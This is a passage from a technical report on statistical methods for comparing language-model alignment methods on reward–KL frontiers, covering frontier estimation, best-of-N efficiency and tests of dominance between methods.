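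StoNED fits a rising, concave curve, which is the shape theory predicts for a reward–KL frontier. But its second stage still needs an assumed distribution for u, and the moment-based version fails in the same way when the skewness has the wrong sign. Zheng and colleagues also object that StoNED fixes the curve's shape before estimating the errors, so it can't give precise points more weight than noisy ones. In their tests on global health data, it failed to converge.

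Other estimators let the noise and the inefficiency vary along the curve. Simar and Wilson describe one by Kumbhakar and colleagues, which fits a small stochastic frontier model around each input level. It would handle the method whose training becomes unstable at high KL, but it needs enough points near each K to estimate the skewness there.

Hall and Simar showed in 2002 that we can't drop the assumed shapes altogether. Even if the noise is symmetric and many firms lie close to the frontier, different combinations of noise and inefficiency can produce exactly the same data. Their estimator avoids this problem by treating the noise as small. It worked well in simulations where the signal's standard deviation was five times the noise's.

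### Why normal noise hides the edge

Assuming normal noise makes the frontier identifiable even when inefficiency is left unspecified, but the estimate improves very slowly as the number of points grows. In the simplest case, a frontier of constant height, *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements* (Brunel, Klusowski and Yang, 2018) estimates the height by taking the highest of n observations and subtracting about σ_v·√(2 ln n), which is roughly the largest of n normal errors. Even when σ_v is known, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(ln n). *Estimating the endpoint of a distribution* (Goldenshluger and Tsybakov, 2004) suggests that no estimator can do much better without further assumptions.

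A rough argument explains why. Raising the frontier by δ makes points at a height x above it more common, by a factor of about exp(δx/σ_v²). Having more runs close to the frontier also makes such points more common, by a factor that hardly depends on x. To tell the two explanations apart, we need points at large x, but the highest of n points is only about σ_v·√(2 ln n) above the frontier. At that height, a rise of

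δ = 0.69·σ_v/√(2 ln n)

has the same effect as doubling the number of runs near the frontier. With σ_v = 0.3, δ is 0.07 for 100 runs and still 0.04 for a million. Halving it means raising n to the fourth power, so 100 runs would have to become 100 million.

When σ_v is also unknown, the rate is no worse. Kneip, Simar and Van Keilegom (2012), in *Boundary estimation in the presence of measurement error with unknown variance*, estimate the frontier and σ_v together, using a histogram for the inefficiency distribution. They prove that the frontier's error again shrinks as (ln n)^(−1/2). If the true distribution is smooth and the method penalizes jagged histograms, the rate improves to (ln n)^(−3/2). At that rate, halving the error from a 100-point sample takes about 1,500 points, which is conceivable.

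Kneip and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 to 500 points, and their method performed reasonably well when the noise was small. In the simplest of these, however, they chose the penalty that gave the lowest error, which requires knowing the true answer. They suggest using a bootstrap to choose the penalty on real data.

The problem would be much easier if the noise had a sharp limit. In a formula that *Shape without scale* (2026) takes from Goldenshluger and Tsybakov, the estimation error shrinks as a power of n if the noise can't exceed a known bound. The rate is n^(−1/2) if the densities of noise and inefficiency both stop abruptly at their limits. But the noise in a mean reward over hundreds of prompts is very close to normal, even if each score is bounded.

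δ is also proportional to σ_v, so alignment researchers can lower δ by reducing the noise. Four times as many prompts would halve the evaluation noise, and four times as many runs would halve the seed noise in a setting's average. Either is far more practical than collecting 100 million noisy points.

### Error in KL

The standard model allows for noise in the output but treats the inputs as exact. Dhawan and Jochumzen (1999), in *Stochastic Frontier Production Function With Errors-In-Variables*, tested it on simulated samples of 500 firms whose inputs were measured with error. In the simulation, a 1% increase in capital raised output by 0.6% and a 1% increase in labour raised it by 0.5%. When measurement error made up 30% of the variance in the measured inputs, the standard model estimated 0.42% for capital and 0.65% for labour, wrongly ranking labour above capital.

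The estimate of average efficiency was still correct, because normal errors in the inputs only add to the estimate of σ_v, but the scores of individual firms became less accurate. In a reward–KL plot, the corresponding effect would be too flat a fitted curve, because errors in K spread the points horizontally.

The key quantity is the *reliability ratio*, the true variance of the input divided by its measured variance. For KL it is usually high. Measuring KL on 512 prompts with one response each might give a standard error of 0.21 nats. If the true KLs in a sweep have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the ratio is then 99.5%, and the slope is almost unaffected. But if each setting has only one run and we want a curve through the settings' *average* positions, the variation in KL between seeds also counts as error. If that variation has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the ratio falls to 69%,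 about as bad as in the simulation.

Researchers have proposed several corrections for input error. *Measurement error corrected stochastic frontier analysis* (2026) builds the error into the likelihood and finds much less bias in simulations. *Nonparametric Frontier Estimation from Noisy Data* (Florens, Schwarz and Van Bellegem) modifies the order-m frontier to allow for normally distributed input error of unknown size.

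The closest parallel to alignment comes from finance. Lamb and Tee (2024), in *Using stochastic frontier analysis instead of data envelopment analysis*, fit a frontier to estimates of the risk and return of investments. They use *simulation-extrapolation*, which adds more noise to the data in steps, refits the model each time and extrapolates the trend back to zero noise. An alignment researcher could add noise without simulating it by evaluating on a half or a quarter of the prompts, which would also preserve the covariance between the errors in reward and KL.

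Dhawan and Jochumzen's model assumes that the errors in input and output are independent. When reward and KL are measured on the same responses, their errors largely cancel near the frontier, so assuming independence would overstate the noise σ_v. The right noise for each point is the standard error of R̂ − βK̂, where β is the frontier's slope at that point.

Another approach is to redraw the data. *Data Envelopment Analysis models with imperfect knowledge of input and output values* (Ferreira, Figueira and colleagues, 2021) repeatedly draws new values for each hospital's inputs and outputs from a range around the recorded ones, rerunning DEA each time. This suits rounding errors, such as when a hospital reports 12,000 patients but the true number could be anything from 11,500 to 12,499. It handles sampling noise poorly, because the recorded values already contain the noise and redrawing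 adds it again. With 20 equally good runs, redrawing increases the average error in the highest measured reward from 1.87σ to 2.64σ.

### What repeated runs can identify

With firms, skewness often has to do all the work because each firm appears once. An alignment researcher can train a setting several times. For run j of setting i, the model becomes

R_ij = f(K_i) − u_i + v_ij.

The spread between runs of the same setting gives σ_v directly. If ten settings have three runs each and the pooled standard deviation within settings is 0.3, the noise in each setting's average has a variance of 0.09/3 = 0.03. If the averages vary around the fitted curve with a variance of 0.05, inefficiency accounts for the remaining 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.14. This calculation doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of noise or inefficiency.

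Ten settings are still too few to separate inefficiency from noise. If the curve has three parameters, the 95% interval for the estimated variance of 0.05 runs from about 0.02 to 0.21. The lower end is below the 0.03 that noise alone would produce, so these data are consistent with no differences in inefficiency. At the upper end, inefficiency would have a standard deviation of 0.42 after subtracting the noise variance. Narrowing this range would require more settings, because more runs per setting would only improve the estimate of the noise.

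The frontier's height depends on the average of u, which even a perfect estimate of the variance of u wouldn't determine. With a standard deviation of 0.14, the average is 0.19 if u is half-normal and 0.14 if it is exponential. If the true frontier were 0.5 higher, and every setting therefore a further 0.5 below it, the data would look the same.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Assignment at the Frontier*, get further by assuming that some firms are arbitrarily close to the frontier. They follow firms over several years, treat each firm's inefficiency as constant and use the variation within firms to identify the noise, which need not be symmetric. In their simulations the unconstrained estimates could have very large errors, so they force the fitted distribution to put a minimum share of firms near zero inefficiency.

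They derive a lower bound on average inefficiency as well, using only its variance and skewness. We can obtain such a bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If u is never negative and has standard deviation s and skewness γ, its average is at least

s·(√(γ² + 4) − γ)/2.

If s = 0.14 and the skewness of inefficiency across settings, γ, is 1, then average inefficiency is at least 0.09, even if no setting comes near the frontier. But ten settings give hardly any information about γ.

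Zheng and colleagues' own method best suits summarized alignment results because a researcher could enter each setting's average reward with its known standard error. The method estimates any additional noise and half-normal inefficiency, and fits a flexible curve that can be constrained to be increasing and concave. It can also discard outliers automatically, but this would be risky in a small sweep because an apparent outlier may be the only setting that works.

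### Is a bad seed noise or inefficiency?

Evaluation error is clearly noise, and a badly chosen learning rate is inefficiency. Variation between seeds is harder to classify, because different seeds produce different models. A bad seed is noise if the target is a setting's expected result, as in the formula above, but an avoidable shortfall if the target is the best of several runs.

Economists similarly distinguish persistent inefficiency, which stays with a firm, from inefficiency that changes from year to year. *The generalized panel data stochastic frontier model* (2025) reviews models that estimate both. In alignment, the persistent part would come from the setting and the changing part from the seed. Evaluating each trained model more than once would separate the changing part from evaluation noise.

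However, these models assume that inefficiency has a one-sided distribution, so calling seed variation "inefficiency" means assuming that it is one-sided too. Lourie and colleagues' repeated runs varied almost symmetrically near the best settings, which looks more like noise (v) than inefficiency (u). Occasional collapses do look like inefficiency. A half-normal distribution describes neither pattern well, so it is better to treat ordinary seed variation as noise and report the number of failed runs separately.

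### When is the model worth fitting?

A stochastic frontier model is worth fitting when a study has dozens of settings that differ in more than β, and a measured standard error for each. If the inefficiency scale σ_u equals the noise scale σ_v and skewness is the only evidence, the study needs about 1,300 points for the skewness to be two standard errors from zero. If σ_u is three times σ_v, about 50 are enough. Measuring the noise separately reduces the number further. Spangher and colleagues' sweep, with 27 settings for most algorithms, would have been a reasonable candidate if they had measured KL.

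The settings should also be a random sample from a defined population. Firms at least form a real population, but the researcher chooses which settings go into a sweep. Adding five terrible learning rates to the grid would raise σ_u and change the estimated inefficiency of every other setting, even though those models had not changed. If the hyperparameters come from a random search over stated ranges, u has a clear interpretation as the reward a developer loses by picking a setting at random from those ranges.

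The model isn't worth fitting to the usual plot, which has four values of β and one run at each. Four points are too few to estimate the distribution of u, so the scores would mostly reflect whichever distribution was assumed. It is better to repeat the runs and compare the methods' average curves directly.

The model is also unnecessary when the noise is very small. With σ_u = 0.3 and σ_v = 0.03, a run 0.2 below the frontier has an expected inefficiency of 0.198, almost the same as its measured gap.

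## How close do alignment methods come to the theoretical limit?

In a 2026 comparison on two tasks, the best PPO, GRPO and DPO runs achieved 55–77% of the highest reward gain possible within the KL budget. Best-of-N came much closer to the limit. Variation between seeds is too small to explain the shortfall, although it could change how the three training methods rank.

Anyone who can sample and score the reference model's responses can estimate the reward–KL limit for all policies before training, because that limit doesn't depend on any trained model. Economists can rarely measure how far firms fall short of the equivalent limit, because they have to infer it from firms that may all be inefficient.

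### The limit from reference samples

The formula for the optimal policy implies that, for a given prompt,

r(y) = β·log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Averaging this over responses from π_β gives β·KL(π_β‖π_ref) + β·log Z. Averaging it over responses from π_ref gives −β·KL(π_ref‖π_β) + β·log Z. The difference is the optimal reward gain:

R = β·[KL(π_β‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_β)].

The sum in brackets is called the *Jeffreys divergence*. In the earlier toy case, where β = 0.455 raises the share of good responses from 10% to 50%, the two divergences are 0.51 and 0.37 nats. Their sum times β is 0.4, which matches the gain in the table.

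Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this as their first theorem. It can't be used directly, because it requires the optimal policy. Their second theorem removes that obstacle by writing the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

R = Cov(r, exp(r/β)/Z).

The second factor averages 1 and says how much more likely π_β makes each response. The covariance is therefore the reweighted mean reward minus the ordinary mean. To estimate it, we draw n responses from the reference model, score them and give each a weight:

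- w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ exp(r_j/β)
- R̂ = Σ w_i·r_i − (plain average of r_i)
- K̂ = Σ w_i·log(n·w_i)

The last line rearranges their KL estimator. Repeating the calculation on the same responses for many values of β traces the whole frontier. If training and evaluation use different rewards, the weights should use the training reward. The paper's definition of the estimator seems to swap the names of the two rewards, but the theorem is clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the same reweighting to 8,192 responses per prompt.

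### The normal case

Suppose the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by exp(r/β) moves the distribution up by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the square-root formula given earlier for small K is exact here at every K:

R = σ√(2K).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no algorithm can exceed this value if the rewards are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The idea that reward grows with √K is exactly right for normal rewards, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far when they say their theorem disproves it. The advantage of their formula is that it works for any distribution.

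Best-of-N has a KL of log N − (N − 1)/N under conditions discussed below. With normal rewards, it compares with the limit as follows:

| N | K (nats) | Gain | Limit at the same K | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 93% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85σ | 4.05σ | 95% |

Best-of-N falls short of the limit because it narrows the reward distribution as well as shifting it. The optimal policy keeps the standard deviation of rewards at σ, while best-of-16 reduces it to about 0.54σ. This narrowing adds KL divergence without raising the mean reward.

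The gap between best-of-N and the optimal policy depends on the reward distribution. For the same reward gain, best-of-16 needs 0.28 nats more KL divergence than the optimal policy if rewards are normally distributed, but only 0.002 nats more if they are uniformly distributed. For uniform rewards, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that drawing N from a Poisson distribution keeps the excess below 0.007 nats at every reward level.

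Best-of-N can also do much worse. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses that have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 gets only two thirds of the reward gain possible at its KL, and best-of-N doesn't come close to the frontier until N is about 50. The paper's alternative draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). This approximates π_β if n is large enough.

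Differences between prompts widen the gap. If σ is 0.5 for half the prompts and 1.5 for the rest, best-of-16 drops from 92% of the limit to 82%, because best-of-16 uses the same KL on every prompt, while the optimal policy uses more where rewards vary more.

### When is the KL formula for best-of-N right?

Each response has a percentile u among the reference model's rewards for that prompt. If the rewards are continuous, a single response's u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the u of the best of N responses has density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log N − (N − 1)/N. Mroueh shows that this average equals the KL of best-of-N if the reward also identifies the response uniquely. Otherwise it is generally only an upper bound on the KL.

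Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula can greatly overestimate the KL of best-of-N. If a model has only two responses, each with probability one half, the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 for N = 16 and keeps growing with N. They also prove that the overestimate is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. With δ = 0.00001, this bound is 0.005 nats for N = 16, but it is too large to be useful for N = 10,000. A long response rarely has a probability that high, though a stock refusal might.

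Their correction uses ε, the probability of the returned response under the reference model:

K̂ = (1 − ε)^N·[log N + (N − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + q·log(q/ε), where q = 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

This estimate is close to the usual formula when Nε is small and to −log ε when Nε is large. We average it over many returned responses. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is never below the true KL, and tens of thousands of numerical experiments support the conjecture.

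The correction assumes that no two responses have the same reward, so it fails for pass-or-fail scores. Suppose 10% of responses pass, and there are very many distinct passing and failing responses. The true KL of best-of-16 is 1.42 nats if ties are broken at random, but both the formula and the correction give 1.84. Best-of-N is exactly optimal here because, like π_β, it only changes the proportion of passing responses, but the overestimated KL would make it look inefficient.

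### What the experiments found

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two tasks. Pythia-1B had to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and Zephyr-7B had to respond safely to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers. They estimated each limit from 10,000 reference responses per prompt, varying β from 0.01 to 10, and used Beirami and colleagues' correction for the KL of best-of-N.

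These are the highest gains within the KL range that the estimated limit covers:

| Method | BeaverTails, K up to 9.14 | TL;DR, K up to 7.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N, N up to 10,000 | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO, best of 13 or 15 runs | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO, best of 13 or 15 runs | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| DPO, best of 18 runs | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

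The percentages compare each method with the limit at the top of the KL range. A run that reached its highest gain at a lower KL would have a higher percentage if compared with the limit at that KL.

For their main plot, Monteiro Paes and colleagues generally chose the run with the highest gain. They made an exception for PPO on TL;DR, where they rejected the top two runs as too noisy. The next best run had a gain of 0.187, or 48% of the limit.

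### Could the gap be noise?

None of the 92 runs came within 20% of the theoretical limit on either task. Choosing the best of 13 to 18 runs makes the trained methods look better, so it can't have created the gap between them and the limit.

There is less evidence about how much results vary between seeds. Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated PPO and GRPO with five seeds on each task and reported the area under each run's reward–KL curve. The standard deviation was 2–4% of the mean area on BeaverTails and 13–15% on TL;DR. If gains vary by similar percentages, GRPO's best run is about 8 standard deviations below the limit on BeaverTails and 2.5 below it on TL;DR. Even the smaller gap is hard to attribute to bad luck, because the run was already selected as the best of 15.

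PPO's highest gain on TL;DR was 0.214, so its area over 7.96 nats can be at most 1.7, yet four of the five seeds have areas between 2.2 and 2.4. These larger areas must come from better runs than those in the sweep or from a wider KL range. Area is a poor measure of efficiency when runs end at different KLs, because a run gains area just by moving further from the reference model.

In the sweep table, five GRPO runs on TL;DR have identical listed settings, and their gains range from 0.249 to 0.277, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Their average gain is 0.13 below the limit, more than ten times the standard deviation. Two GRPO runs on BeaverTails with identical listed settings are further apart, at 2.104 and 1.909, though the table may omit some difference between them.

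The methods fall short of the theoretical limit, but their order is not established. GRPO led PPO by only 0.033 on BeaverTails, and PPO had the larger average area on both tasks.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning, but poor tuning is another plausible explanation. On BeaverTails, DPO's best run used the lowest β and learning rate tried, and on TL;DR it used the highest of both, so better settings may lie outside the ranges tested. DPO was also trained without the reward model used to score it, so it optimized a somewhat different objective.

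### What 10,000 samples can't show

The estimated KL equals log n minus the entropy of the weights, so it can't exceed log n, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 responses. A better estimator wouldn't remove this limit in general, because *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no guaranteed lower bound on KL from n samples can exceed the order of log n.

The distance from this ceiling shows how many responses the estimate effectively uses. At 7.96 nats, the weights have the same entropy as an even split between 3.5 responses. At 9.14 nats, the equivalent number is 1.07, so the right-hand end of the BeaverTails curve depends on roughly one response per prompt, the one with the highest reward.

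That weakens the evidence for best-of-N at high KL. Best-of-10,000 also returns the highest-scoring of 10,000 responses, so its gain must nearly match the high-KL end of the estimated limit, whatever the true limit is. If rewards were normally distributed, the estimate at 9.14 nats would be about 3.85σ, while the true limit would be 4.28σ. The finding that best-of-N stays near the estimated limit at lower KL is more informative. Yang and colleagues had already proved that best-of-N approaches the optimum as N grows, but only for simplified language models and rewards.

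For trained methods, the error makes the reported gap too small. The limit can be written as

F(K) = min over β of [β·log Z + βK] − (mean reference reward),

because β·log Z is the best attainable value of mean reward minus βK. The estimate replaces Z with a sample average. The logarithm of an average is too low in expectation, and taking a minimum over noisy values lowers it further. The estimated limit is therefore too low on average at every K.

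The random error grows quickly as β falls. Here are the standard errors for one prompt with normal rewards and 10,000 responses:

| β | K (nats) | Limit | Error in R̂ at fixed β | Error in the curve's height at fixed K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71σ | 1 | 1.41σ | 0.05σ | 0.015σ |
| 0.50σ | 2 | 2.00σ | 0.16σ | 0.035σ |
| 0.41σ | 3 | 2.45σ | 0.53σ | 0.08σ |

The fourth column is computed from the large-sample variance that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive, which in this case is σ²[e^(2K)(1 + 2K) − 1]/n. The last column uses a variance derived for this report, σ²[(e^(2K) − 1)/(2K) − 1]/n. This variance is much smaller because the errors in R̂ and K̂ mostly move the point along the curve. Averaging over prompts reduces both errors but not the downward bias.

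These formulas stop being useful at higher KL. At 5 nats, the first gives a standard error of 4.9σ, more than the expected highest reward among the 10,000 responses. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that variance calculations are sensitive to rare, very large weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, avoid this by studying the average absolute error, and show that reweighting needs about e^K samples, multiplied by a safety factor that depends on how much the log-ratio varies. With normal rewards and a margin of one standard deviation of the log-ratio, √(2K), 10,000 samples are enough up to about 5.8 nats and 1,000 up to about 4.1. For a small mean squared error, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a stricter requirement, which 10,000 samples meet only up to about 4.6 nats.

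Monteiro Paes and colleagues draw 95% bootstrap bands around their curves, but resampling can't account for high-reward responses missing from the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example at about 8 nats where the estimated standard error is small but the actual error is large. They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, and trusting the estimate only if that share is small on average, such as below 1%. A plot of the limit could stop at the KL where this check fails.

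### What the distance adds to a ranking

At a given KL, we subtract every method's reward from the same limit, so the differences between methods stay the same and knowing the limit can't make an uncertain ranking more certain. It does show how much the ranking matters. At the top of the range on BeaverTails, GRPO and PPO were 0.033 apart and both were more than 0.6 below the limit, so improving either method could raise reward far more than choosing between them.

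The vertical distance from the limit can serve as an inefficiency score. It has an advantage over FDH and DEA scores because adding a method or a lucky seed doesn't change it. The limit also helps detect errors, because a point clearly above a well-estimated limit must have a wrong reward or KL value, or come from different prompts.

A method's distance from the limit doesn't reflect how much computation it uses. Best-of-16 generates 16 responses for every prompt, while a trained model generates one, so a developer serving many users may reasonably prefer a PPO model that is further from the limit. Being close to the limit under a proxy reward also doesn't guarantee good responses, because the proxy may not be the right thing to maximize.

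## When do the data show that one method dominates another?

To show that method A dominates method B over a range of KL, the data must rule out, at every KL in the range, that B is at least as good. A higher curve is much weaker evidence. In the earlier two-method example, A's frontier is above B's at every positive KL, but with one run per setting, the data support an advantage only near 3 nats. Confirming the full claim would take about 40 runs per setting.

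### Which claim should be the null?

A statistical test tries to reject a null hypothesis. For dominance, there are two possible nulls:

- **Dominance:** A is at least as good as B at every KL. Rejecting this shows that A doesn't dominate B.
- **Non-dominance:** B is at least as good as A at one KL or more. Rejecting this shows that A dominates B.

Failing to reject the first null is not evidence of dominance, since it may only mean that there were too few runs. Suppose B is better by 0.1 at some KL, and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.1. With one run of each method, a 5% test at that KL fails to reject A's superiority 83% of the time. With 20 runs of each, it fails only 6% of the time. Tests of this null therefore give researchers who want to claim that A dominates a reason to collect less data.

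Economists debated the choice of null while studying *stochastic dominance*. One income distribution dominates another if, at every income level, a smaller share of people falls below that level. As with reward–KL frontiers, one curve must stay on one side of another over a whole range. Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, developed tests of the full set of inequalities, with dominance as the null. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, attribute this choice partly to convention and convenience. They used non-dominance as the null instead, because rejecting it leaves only dominance.

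A rank-based test shows how little a failure to reject can mean. Beare and Clarke (2022), in *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance*, study a statistic that grows as the supposedly dominant sample falls below the other. Its 5% critical value for large independent samples is 0.48. Suppose we have three runs of each method at the same KL, and all of A's rewards are lower than all of B's. The statistic is then only 0.41, so the test doesn't reject the claim that A dominates B. (An exact permutation test would just reach 5%.)

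Dominance is still the right null for refuting a published claim of dominance. Arvanitis, McGee and Post (2026) use this null in *Empirical Likelihood Tests for Pairwise Stochastic Dominance* to test ten option-trading strategies. They didn't expect any strategy to dominate, because each gives up one advantage for another, and their new test rejected more of the implausible dominance claims than two older tests did.

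As Simar and Wilson describe it, the usual two-group test for production frontiers compares the groups' average efficiencies. It scores each firm against its own group's frontier, which hides any difference between the frontiers, so it tests neither null hypothesis.

### The difference curve and its range

We can turn the comparison into a question about a single curve:

D(K) = R_A(K) − R_B(K).

R_A(K) and R_B(K) are the rewards at K nats on the two methods' frontiers, which are drawn through each setting's average. A's models are at 2, 4 and 8 nats and B's are at 3, 5 and 9, so a reasonable range for comparing them is 3 to 9 nats. The range can extend past A's last model because a developer with a budget of 9 nats can use A's 8-nat model.

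The range can't include K = 0, because both methods start from the reference model. D(0) is therefore exactly zero, and non-dominance is true there whatever the data. Comparisons of income distributions have the same problem, because both curves are zero below the lowest income. Davidson and Duclos show that the test statistic at the lowest observation is always close to 1, below the 1.645 needed at the 5% level.

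Starting the comparison at a KL slightly above zero helps less than the plot may suggest. In the example, both frontiers are straight lines from the reference model up to 2 nats, so the gap and its standard error shrink in proportion, and their ratio stays at 3.2 however close to zero we start. That ratio is based on models at 2 and 5 nats and on the assumption that developers can mix them with the reference model. Models actually trained to a very small KL would have very small reward gains, and at a small enough KL, evaluation noise would hide any difference between them.

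Researchers should choose the KL range before seeing the results, for example from the KL budgets that developers might plausibly set. Otherwise they can narrow it to the part where their method happened to win. If two identical methods, A and B, are tested at five KL values with independent errors, A will appear significantly better at one or more of them 23% of the time. The chance that either method will appear significantly better at one or more values is 41%.

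For researchers who have no particular range in mind, Davidson and Duclos suggest instead fixing one end and finding the longest range over which the test rejects non-dominance. This range works like a confidence limit, so it depends on the sample size as well as the true curves. Using data on about 25,000 British and 49,600 American households, they could show at the 5% level that Britain had less poverty for every poverty line from $1,550 to $5,680, though they considered lines up to $7,500 plausible.

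### The intersection-union test

The simplest test of non-dominance requires A to be significantly better at every KL in the range:

1. Fix the range and the significance level, such as 5%.
2. At each KL, divide the estimated D(K) by its standard error to get z.
3. Find the smallest z in the range.
4. Conclude that A dominates only if the smallest z exceeds 1.645.

This is called an *intersection-union test*, and it needs no correction for testing many points. If A doesn't dominate B, then B is at least as good at some KL. We would wrongly conclude that A dominates only if A also passed the test at that KL, which happens at most 5% of the time.

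The test assumes that the errors are roughly normal and that we know their standard deviation. If we estimate the standard deviation from a few runs, the threshold should come from a t-distribution. With three runs of each method at one KL value, the threshold is 2.13.

The test is often too cautious. If the curves touch at two KLs with independent errors, a 5% test at each KL will pass at both only 0.25% of the time. Davidson and Duclos simulated distributions that touched at one point. With 64 observations from one group and 43 from the other, a nominal 5% test rejected non-dominance only 0.9% of the time. Bootstrapping from distributions adjusted to touch at one point raised this to 3.3%, and with 128 and 91 observations the bootstrap was accurate.

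The test is also slightly stricter than this report's definition of dominance, which allows the curves to touch. If they touch somewhere in the range, A may dominate by definition, but the test will detect this at most 5% of the time.

### The two-method example

Suppose each reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, the KL values are exact, and the same models always define each frontier. At 3 nats, A's frontier is the average of its 2-nat and 4-nat models. B's is 60% of its 5-nat model's reward, since the rest of the mixture is the reference model, whose gain is exactly zero. The standard error of the gap is therefore

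0.1 × √(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.093.

The same calculation at the other KLs gives:

| K (nats) | Gap | Standard error | z | Runs per setting for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.093 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.128 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.127 | 0.4 | 41 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.127 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.141 | 0.7 | 13 |

These five points are enough to test the whole range. Both frontiers are straight between neighboring points, so the gap minus 1.645 standard errors reaches its minimum on each stretch at one of the ends.

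A is ahead everywhere but passes the test only at 3 and 4 nats, so we can't conclude that A dominates from 3 to 9 nats. If we had fixed the lower end at 3 in advance, the longest range we could claim would be 3 to about 4.3 nats.

Keeping the same models on each frontier makes these results look more certain than they are. B's 3-nat model is 0.09 below the line from the reference model to the 5-nat model, so it doesn't affect B's frontier here. If the plotted rewards were the true ones, new seeds would lift the 3-nat model above that line about 22% of the time, which would raise B's frontier and narrow the gap.

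### How many runs would the full claim need?

The gap at 5 nats determines how many runs are needed, because it is the smallest relative to its error. With 41 runs of each of the six settings, or 246 in all, A would have about an 80% chance of passing the test at every KL value. At about 20 minutes per run, as for Li's smaller model, these runs would take about 82 processor-hours.

Giving every setting the same number of runs is wasteful, though. B's 5-nat setting and A's 4-nat setting contribute most of the error at 5 nats. A total of 144 runs would give about the same chance if B's 5-nat setting got 50, A's 4-nat setting got 38, the settings at 8 and 9 nats got 25 each, and the other two got 3 each.

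Both plans assume a true gap of 0.05 at 5 nats, but the gap's 95% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.30. Five runs per setting would be enough at that KL if the true gap were 0.15, and no number of runs would be enough if it were zero.

A weaker claim may be more useful. A researcher could choose a margin in advance, such as 0.1 of reward, and test whether A is worse than B by more than that anywhere in the range. To do this, the researcher would add 0.1 to every gap before computing z. In the example, five runs per setting would give nearly an 80% chance of showing that A is never worse by more than 0.1. A developer choosing a method may need only that result and a clear advantage for A at 3 nats.

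### A simultaneous band

A *simultaneous band* shows where A is better without requiring it to be better everywhere. The steps are:

1. Resample the experiment, keeping the settings fixed, and redraw both frontiers.
2. At each KL, subtract the original D(K) from the resampled one and divide by the standard error.
3. Record the largest of these values over the whole range.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and find the value c that 95% of the recorded maxima don't exceed.
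5. Draw the lower edge of the band at D(K) − c standard errors.

Subtracting the original curve in step 2 is called *re-centring*. Without it, the maxima would include the observed gap as well as the error in estimating it. Arvanitis and colleagues describe the same technique for tests based on the largest violation of dominance.

Wherever the lower edge is above zero, we can say that A is better, with 95% confidence for all those KLs together. The band is valid only if the bootstrap reproduces the real variation, which it can't do with one run per setting. In the example we know the standard deviation, so we can simulate the errors instead, which gives c ≈ 2.2. The lower edge is then 0.11 at 3 nats, about zero at 4, −0.23 at 5 and −0.21 at 9. The band therefore supports an advantage for A from 3 to about 4 nats.

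The intersection-union test is the better choice for claiming that A is better *everywhere* in a fixed range, because its threshold is 1.645, compared with 2.2 for the band. The band's threshold is higher because it allows the favourable part of the range to be picked out after seeing the data.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test, like the one Amini and colleagues used, can also compare the heights of two frontiers:

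1. Choose a statistic, such as the largest absolute value of D(K) in the range.
2. Shuffle the labels of whole runs, keeping each run's checkpoints together, and swap labels only between runs that would be interchangeable if the methods were equivalent.
3. Redraw both frontiers and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

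This test does not assume normality and is exact even in small samples, but its null hypothesis is that the methods are equivalent. Rejecting it shows only that the methods differ somewhere. Two frontiers that cross can produce a very small p-value even though neither method dominates. The significant result that Amini and colleagues found for shares of a joint front is therefore evidence that their estimators differ, but it does not prove that one dominates.

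Interchangeability is also a strong requirement. Amini and colleagues varied β over the same range for both estimators, so swapping labels between runs at similar β is reasonable. Swapping labels between a DPO run at β = 0.1 and a PPO run at a target KL of 6 would make little sense, because the two runs could have very different KLs even if the methods had identical frontiers.

Small samples also limit how small the p-value can be. With three runs of each method at one KL, there are 20 ways to assign the method labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. With five runs of each, there are 252 ways, and the smallest is 0.004.

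### Attainment functions

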